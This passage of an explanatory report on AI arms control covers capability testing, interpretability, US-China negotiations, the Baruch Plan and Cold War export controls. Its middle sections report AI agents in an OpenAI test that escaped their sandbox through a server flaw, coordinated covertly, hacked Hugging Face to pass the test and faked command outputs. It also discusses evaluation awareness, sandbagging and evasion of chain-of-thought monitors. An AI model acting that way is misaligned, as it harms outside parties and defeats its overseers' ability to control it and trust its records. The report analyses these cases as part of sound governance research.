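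The model's most questionable assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When another company publishes a comparable AI model, both groups can download it on the same day. If both groups get substitutes mainly this way, withholding a model does not put ordinary defenders behind sophisticated attackers, and it gives selected defenders a head start. The case against withholding is stronger when attackers can steal or distil the withheld model months before a comparable one is published.

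## Why can an inspector not read off what a model can do?

Before a company can withhold a dangerous model or a government can license one, somebody has to establish that the model is dangerous. With weapons, a measurement is often enough to tell. For example, inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the similar SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that treaty checks of this kind rest on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate against objective standards, and they find no equivalent for AI.

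An inspector who receives a file of model weights can estimate the number of parameters from the file's length and use a digital fingerprint to check whether two copies are identical. Neither check shows what the model can do. Further training changes the values of the parameters but usually not their number, so a model that can write working exploits and one that has lost that ability can have files of the same size.

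### Estimating capability by running the model

Because inspectors can learn so little from the file, testers run the model and see what it achieves. They often start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 tasks, each requiring the model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded on 42.4% of them, compared with 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

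A model may score low on a test because it lacks an ability or because it did not use that ability. Commercial models refuse many hacking requests, and a refusal scores the same as a failure. Testers therefore try to draw out hidden ability, a practice known as elicitation, by rewriting the instructions, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or training the model a little further on the task. OpenAI (2026) also switches off the filters that block high-risk requests in its products, to estimate the most a model could do.

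Automatic scoring does not suit every ability, so testers also run expert trials. In some, specialists work through a realistic problem with the model and judge how much it helped. In others, testers compare people who have the model with people who do not. These trials are closer to real use, but they are slow and the result depends on who takes part.

Companies then use the evidence to grade their models, and even a close reader can be less sure of a grade than an inspector usually is when counting the warheads on a missile. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released in November, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable of the two, had reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other areas. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and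 Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these reports in detail, doubted that the models deserved a Critical grade in biology but was not confident that they didn't.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

When a model completes a task without cheating, testers know that it can do it, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with those instructions, tools and budget. Even the number of attempts matters. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts on average and the attempts are independent, testers who run it 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, while testers who run it 500 times have a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

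A model can also score higher by spending more computing power on a problem before it answers, and Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. The UK's AI Security Institute capped the length of Kimi K3's attempts on its simulated network, but an attacker with more money could set a higher cap. Users can also connect a model to better tools than the testers had. In all these cases, the weights are the same ones that were tested.

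An upper limit on AI capabilities inferred from tests can go out of date within months as new models appear. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. None had finished it. By July the best closed models were completing a different simulated attack more often than not. Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite the Centre's figures, treat such evaluations as evidence of the direction of progress, not of its limit.

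When a model scores 100% on a benchmark, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, the test cannot show how much further the model's ability goes. A high score can also overstate ability if the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of ExploitBench using software flaws from the previous three months.

### When a model recognises the test

A warhead gives off the same neutrons whether or not anybody is measuring them, but a language model responds to its input, and a test can look different from ordinary use. When a model's written reasoning or internal activity contains signs that it is treating a situation as a test, researchers call this evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave better than it would in real use, or it might hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

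OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to system card highlights relayed by Mowshowitz. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The publication Transformer reported in September 2026 that Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, had concluded that because the model recognised tests so often, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

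One of OpenAI's results is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI tested whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. According to its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The improvement may come from better training or from a greater tendency to recognise tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

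For now, evaluation awareness probably weakens evidence about a model's conduct more than evidence about its abilities. GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests and still got perfect or near-perfect scores on several of them. But scores alone cannot rule out sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some biological tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz raised sandbagging, though more as a general worry than because of those scores.

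### Looking inside the model

Inspectors would depend less on tests if someone could work out what a model does from its weights. Interpretability research pursues this, and for years its main aim was to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour. Two leading teams have moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey (2026) announced a similar one at Anthropic on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

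Anthropic has a practical reason to want such translations. Its recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read what it does write may miss more.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one translation method, the natural language autoencoder. While a model processes text, its internal state at any point is a long list of numbers called an activation. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and another copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the original state. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find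 cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this.

The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truth, so a description can be plausible but wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods. An activation exists only while the model is processing an input, so an inspector looking for a hidden ability would still have to find an input that makes the model use it. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

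Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful about the older aim. A neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence, because ordinary improvements to that model's design made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. But according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside.

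Even if Cammarata is right, an inspector with a list of what each neuron responds to would not know what millions of them can do together. Fujimoto and Benz find that interpretability does not yet give conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Two rival governments would presumably want evidence at least that strong.

### The controlled object can act

A stored missile does nothing until somebody launches it, but in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being told to.

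OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack with their safeguards turned down. The models ran as agents that could carry out long series of actions by themselves. Their test environments had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through that server. They also used the server as a message board to share discoveries, although they should have worked separately. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the test.

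Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion a day later. Early reports put the damage at several stolen credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

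The incident is also evidence that tests can understate ability. OpenAI judged that agents that pooled their work went well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone, and a benchmark that scores each agent separately would miss this. Safety experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say ...* (2026) thought the models might have reached a risk category in which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development. If they were right, an accident revealed the capability before a formal assessment did.

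Inspectors who arrive after such an event depend on records, and some agents had tried to tamper with them. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had faked the output of its own commands. These trial attempts were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original transcripts.

Many news reports said the models had "gone rogue", and experts disagree about the word. Alan Woodward rejected it in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, saying the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. The social scientist Hannes Cools stressed in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company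 for sidelining basic engineering practice and says that talk of autonomous machines lets it escape responsibility. OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know the message board existed.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour far outside what the company intended. He told Scientific American that hacking another firm was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. The agents' written reasoning supports his view. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal of finding a solution. It is therefore incomplete to say that the models simply followed instructions.

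The word is misleading if it suggests malice or excuses the company. But nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and arms control has little experience with weapons that can break a rule while their owners are trying to follow it.

### Measuring inputs and procedures instead

Regulators can reply that they have seldom measured danger directly. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium without predicting what a government would do with a bomb. Export officials check a chip's processing score rather than the abilities of the models a buyer might train on it. An AI inspector could likewise check how much compute was used to train a model, which tests the developer ran, who could access the weights and how well the test environment was isolated.

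There is a good case for both kinds of check. Daley defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large training run can leave evidence before the model is finished. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can practise containment. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, suggested after the incident that OpenAI should have physically separated its test environment from the rest of the world. An inspector could check for that separation without understanding the model.

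Compute, however, has no fixed relation to capability. As algorithms improve, a training run below a compute threshold can produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. Training compute also doesn't reflect any ability a model gains from reasoning for longer after training. A compute figure is therefore better for deciding which models to test than for certifying that a model is safe.

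Procedures can fail in ways nobody has foreseen. An inspector who visited OpenAI in June with a checklist would have found test environments without direct internet access, and might well have approved them. Physical separation would have closed the route the agents used, but a company cannot keep a model isolated once customers are using it.

An inspector also needs permission to examine the procedures. METR's report describes three investigators who worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of how well its safeguards worked.

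The timing of a check also matters. Governments have focused on the terms for releasing models to the public. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

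## What would make rival states and private firms accept limits?

As New START showed, a treaty between great powers lasts only while each of them expects to be better off staying in it. A limit on AI would depend on the same expectation, and also on the cooperation of the companies that own the technology.

### Companies own the technology

The governments that discussed atomic energy in 1946 owned the bombs, or the programmes to build them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the first attempts to control nuclear technology, contrasts this with AI, which is mostly developed by private companies that will probably continue regardless of what governments do.

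Limiting AI now would have a higher economic cost than limiting nuclear technology would have had in the 1940s. Nobody knew then what nuclear technology was worth to the economy, so a government that gave it up would mainly have lost military power. AI companies already serve more than a billion people, and a broad limit would reduce their revenue and their countries' economic growth. Horowitz and Kahn add that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available.

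Private ownership also adds a political step. A government carries out an arms treaty by giving orders to its armed forces, but to carry out an AI treaty it would first have to bind companies that can lobby and sue. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that a government can bind a company quickly when it wants to. But a domestic fight can damage diplomacy. In 1945 and 1946, Congress was deciding who should run America's atomic plants while officials were drafting plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the two disputes became entangled, and that scientists who supported international control spent much of their energy on the domestic bill.

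Companies may accept limits that also apply to their rivals. A company that delays a model on its own loses customers to them, but it loses much less if a law delays everyone.

### What a lead is worth

Whether a government is willing to sign also depends on how much it values being ahead in AI. If the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, a country that is six months behind is at a disadvantage but not defenseless. The leading country could then accept a narrow limit, for example on models that are good at hacking, without risking its security. Cheating would bring only a modest gain, and the other side could respond once it found out.

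But neither side would have much reason to accept a broad limit. The leader would lose part of its advantage, and the laggard might lose its chance to catch up. Horowitz and Kahn also consider it possible that models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business and military work, in which case the laggard would have less to fear from staying second.

Rivals would also find it hard to agree on where to stop. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, further warheads add little, so it can accept a ceiling. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would likewise add little.

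Others expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, to give whoever builds it first a lasting and decisive lead. Horowitz and Kahn concede that this could happen but call the concept ambiguous and unproven. If the race did have a single winner, a simple calculation shows when each side would prefer a deal.

Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country and losing is worth 0, and racing carries a risk r of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If the leader's chance of winning without a disaster is p, racing is worth p(1 − r) to the leader and (1 − p)(1 − r) to the laggard. A deal that avoids the disaster and treats both equally is worth 0.5 to each. The laggard always prefers this deal, but the leader prefers it only if r is greater than 1 − 0.5/p.

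| Leader's chance of winning the race | Risk of disaster above which the leader prefers an equal deal |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 95% | 47% |

A leader who is far ahead must therefore think the race is very dangerous before an equal deal looks attractive. Both sides could accept an unequal deal at a lower risk of disaster. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 10%, racing is worth 0.72 of the prize to the leader and 0.18 to the laggard, so both would gain from a split of 0.78 to 0.22. But the laggard would have to trust a much stronger rival to keep its promise.

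The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each values racing at 0.72. A deal would then have to give them 1.44 in total, but there is only 1 to divide. The calculation also assumes that the deal holds. If one hidden project could decide the contest, each side would want to be nearly certain that the other had none, and New START never provided that level of certainty.

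Several writers doubt that a lead in AI could be so decisive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other even after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with human-level abilities, because a country that lost the race would still have its nuclear weapons.

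*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and two of them give further reasons to doubt how much the leader in AI would gain. Ord cites Soviet spying on the American bomb programme to argue that key ideas would leak even under wartime secrecy, leaving rivals close behind. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries could deter each other from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. If any of these writers is right, the leader's gain is smaller or less certain, and a deal is easier to accept.

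However, Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz also reviews, find that a race is particularly risky when competitors are closely matched. A deal may therefore be easiest to accept when failing to reach one would be worst.

### How the Baruch Plan failed

Governments tried to negotiate limits on atomic weapons, which many people considered decisive, while only the United States had them. In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The US State Department then asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan.

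The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 concluded that inspections would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the raw materials for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted. Baruch opened by telling the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. The Baruch Plan kept the international authority but left mining and refining to private industry. Under the plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation, and that punishment could include atomic attack. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources,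 while the United States would give up little in the early stages.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. In the vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

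Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan would have required it to disclose both at the start. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

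Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the negotiations. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor to build a bomb quickly. Stalin had committed the Soviet Union to building one and believed it could catch up. Both sides were therefore optimistic about the race, and neither feared it enough to accept the other's terms. By the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

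Hiroshima is evidence against the hope that one shocking demonstration would bring governments to agree on limits, though it is a single case and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. After the bombing, officials took a wider range of plans seriously, and people in the United States considered giving up the country's nuclear monopoly. But Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race.

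### From monopoly to mutual vulnerability

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, but in 1968 it agreed with the United States on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. According to Hatz, a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues attributes the different outcome to the balance between the two powers. By the 1960s each was vulnerable to the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

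They had reason to worry about other countries getting nuclear weapons. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might have them by 1973 and that many others could follow as the cost fell, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Serious negotiations began in 1965, the year after China's first test.

Neither superpower had to give up a warhead to join the treaty, so it is a weak precedent for a cap on American and Chinese frontier models. It is a better precedent for keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals and terrorists, which Washington and Beijing could both want despite their distrust of each other. More of the burden would fall on Beijing, which would have to restrain the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models.

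One way to win consent is to make joining more beneficial than staying out. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together limit non-members' access to essential inputs such as chips.

Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be. In one respect, the powers are closer to parity than they were in 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, while in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models.

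American officials may not see this as parity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in making its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Groves was similarly confident that Soviet industry lagged. Bessent may be right, but a government that expects its rival to stay behind has less reason to bargain.

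### The calls to slow down in 2026

Zaidi and Dafoe note that the world saw what atomic bombs did to cities, while the accident risks of AI are subtler and can sound far-fetched. No AI incident, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, has shown the danger as clearly as Hiroshima showed the danger of atomic bombs.

Some of the most prominent calls for limits have come from people who build the models. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

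*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

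Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called this plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The criticism is partly persuasive for the testing requirements, because a rich company can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models. The rules could also be good even if they serve the industry, since a company that sincerely thought the race was dangerous would want a law that bound its rivals too.

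Foreign competition is a more serious problem for the waiting period. If only American companies waited 60 to 90 days, they could lose most of a three-month lead. They would probably lose less, since they could keep improving their models in other ways. But a president who wants to stay ahead has a reason to refuse the wait unless China accepts something similar.

Researchers also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may miscalculate. On this view, a slowdown could prolong the danger. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that the rapid pace is making developers cut corners, which could lead to catastrophic accidents, misuse or war.

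Trump's statements moved towards accepting some limits on AI, but only if the United States kept its lead. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By the time President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both leaders had rebuffed the American industry's calls to slow down, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). In early November, Trump accepted the idea of guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

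Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He told NBC News afterwards that both leaders saw at least minimal guardrails as a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

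### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China has called for more international governance of AI than the United States has, but it hasn't offered to slow down. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan and proposed a new international body, according to the American think tank NIPP. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes a Chinese summary in which Xi told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. This position suits a country that hopes to catch up, because it could help set the rules without limiting its own development. If Washington proposed a freeze that left American companies ahead, Beijing would probably see it much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

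The September summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

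EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Bessent also expects the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be hard. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing a detailed test of hacking ability could carry the same risk, since the test may show which attacks a government knows about.

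The most specific result came from Shenzhen. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. According to AsiaOne, the agreement doesn't define a major operation or provide a way to check compliance. Both governments presumably want to decide for themselves when to fight, so each can keep the promise without giving up much or trusting the other.

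These agreements would not delay a model or stop a training run. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain open. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

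## What have export controls achieved with machines and with software?

A government can impose export controls without its rival's consent, so it can still use them when negotiations fail, but it needs the cooperation of other countries that could sell the same item. Since the late 1940s, Western governments have applied export controls to machine tools, computers, encryption programs and spyware. The controls on machines lasted for decades, though some machines got through. The main controls on encryption software collapsed within ten years of the first release of a free program in defiance of them.

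### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes it as an informal organisation for coordinating national controls. Members agreed on lists of items, which in the early years included typewriters, and each applied the lists under its own law. CoCom eventually had 17 members, and neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland cooperated with it, according to The Insider.

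The members often disagreed about how much to sell. *The Crumbling Embargo?* describes how American allies rapidly expanded their machinery trade with the Soviet bloc in the 1960s while the United States kept its own stricter controls. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States controlled re-exports, so a machine sold legally to a third country could often be re-exported to the Soviet Union.

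*Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies report by a panel with access to classified intelligence, found that by 1990 most of the Soviet Union's successful acquisitions came through diversions or through legal purchases in countries outside CoCom. Firms in Taiwan and South Korea, for example, were already making whole personal computers, and CoCom freed most personal computers from control in 1990. Soviet spies also collected Western technology. Between 1976 and 1980 the Soviet programme met more than 3,500 specific requests for hardware and documents, and about 70% of the items were subject to export controls.

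Despite all this, the panel found the Soviet Union still at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies. Researchers disagree about how much of that lag CoCom caused. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom broadly worked. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, report that even studies designed to measure the effect of American controls found no substantial evidence that it was significant. Levin, Hsu and Cho mainly blame the Soviet system for the gap, noting that it stayed open after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969. Soviet buyers often obtained a finished product without the engineers, suppliers and management needed to build on it. They also competed with each other. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be pursuing the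 same IBM computer.

The comparison with the 1970s is suggestive but not decisive, because the United States continued to control the most sensitive equipment. The National Academies panel also expected the Soviet armed forces to keep needing some Western technology that Soviet industry could not make or could make only at excessive cost. Controls therefore probably delayed particular military projects, while the general lag had mostly domestic causes.

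If so, similar controls would do less against a country that makes better use of what it gets. Levin and colleagues think Chinese firms are generally better at this than Soviet firms were, although they see some of the same organisational problems in both. Galeev and Sastry add that China sells technology on world markets, can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, and has recruited specialists from leading foreign chip companies.

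### The Toshiba-Kongsberg leak

A noisy propeller makes a submarine easier to find, and cutting a quiet one takes a very precise milling machine. In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB arranged to buy four such machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reconstructs the deal.

CoCom members could not sell the Soviet bloc machine tools that moved along three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine's had nine, but the company told Japan's trade ministry that they were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian facility in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and told its own government that they were for less sophisticated machinery. Both governments accepted these false descriptions and approved the exports. Each machine was two storeys high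 and weighed more than 220 tonnes, so officials could easily see it leave the country, but they had been misled about what it could do.

Two of the machines were installed by December 1983, and Toshiba Machine also sold the same customer four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines. The sales became public only in 1987. By one account, an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported them to CoCom. By another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Estimates of the cost of undoing the damage vary too widely to be a good guide to the true figure. The Pentagon put it at $1 billion or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, while other allegations went as high as $100 billion.

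Governments could still respond, because they had power over the sellers. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. A 1988 US law barred companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years. Japan also tightened its enforcement significantly, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported in March 1988. The Soviet Union kept the machines it had, but they could cut only propellers, so it could not use them to make more milling machines. It had also needed the suppliers' help after delivery. Kongsberg had signed a five-year service agreement, and the suppliers were still adjusting the software at the Soviet plant in 1984.

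### Wassenaar with Russia inside

CoCom closed in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996, with Russia as a member. The arrangement aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and dual-use technology, and unlike CoCom it has no declared enemy. Members meet in Vienna every year to update a munitions list and a dual-use list, and they tell each other about certain exports and refused licences. But participation is voluntary, and each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. CoCom members could review and veto each other's proposed transfers, and *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) stresses that Wassenaar members cannot.

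A single member can block changes to the lists, because the members decide by consensus. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used this power to impede updates, according to Wasil and colleagues. The other members cannot expel Russia, since the arrangement has no procedure for doing so and some of them would object anyway. Instead, they have coordinated outside the arrangement. In 2024, for example, Britain, France, Canada and the United States introduced closely matching national controls on advanced quantum computers.

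Such a workaround can succeed when a few like-minded countries make the item, but it is less useful when many countries can, because any country that stays out could supply it.

### How encryption escaped control

For much of the Cold War, strong encryption came in machines for armies and embassies, and the United States controlled it as a munition. By the 1990s an ordinary computer could encrypt a message with a short program, and banks and online shops needed such programs. The State Department still treated them as munitions, and in practice companies could easily export mass-market versions only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits.

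A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each additional bit doubles the work, so finding a 128-bit key this way was not remotely feasible.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It soon spread abroad over the internet, and from 1992 it used 128-bit keys. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for about three years, but prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

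Another weakness of the software controls was that people could export code in print. In 1994 the State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export a textbook on cryptography, but not a disk containing source code printed in the same book. MIT Press then published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

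Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, including its source code, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, also protected his code. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

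The government had been loosening its controls in stages:

- In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems that gave the authorities a way to recover keys.
- In 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. That July, a machine costing less than $250,000 had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.
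- In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. Anyone who put encryption source code on the internet had only to notify the government.

The controls helped the government somewhat, because much of the software used abroad in the 1990s had weak encryption or none, which made messages easier to read. But the people with most to hide could download PGP. The controls mainly harmed ordinary users and American companies, whose foreign competitors could offer stronger products. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes an assessment that the rules hurt both groups "with little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". Some of the harm outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

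### The 2013 entries on intrusion software

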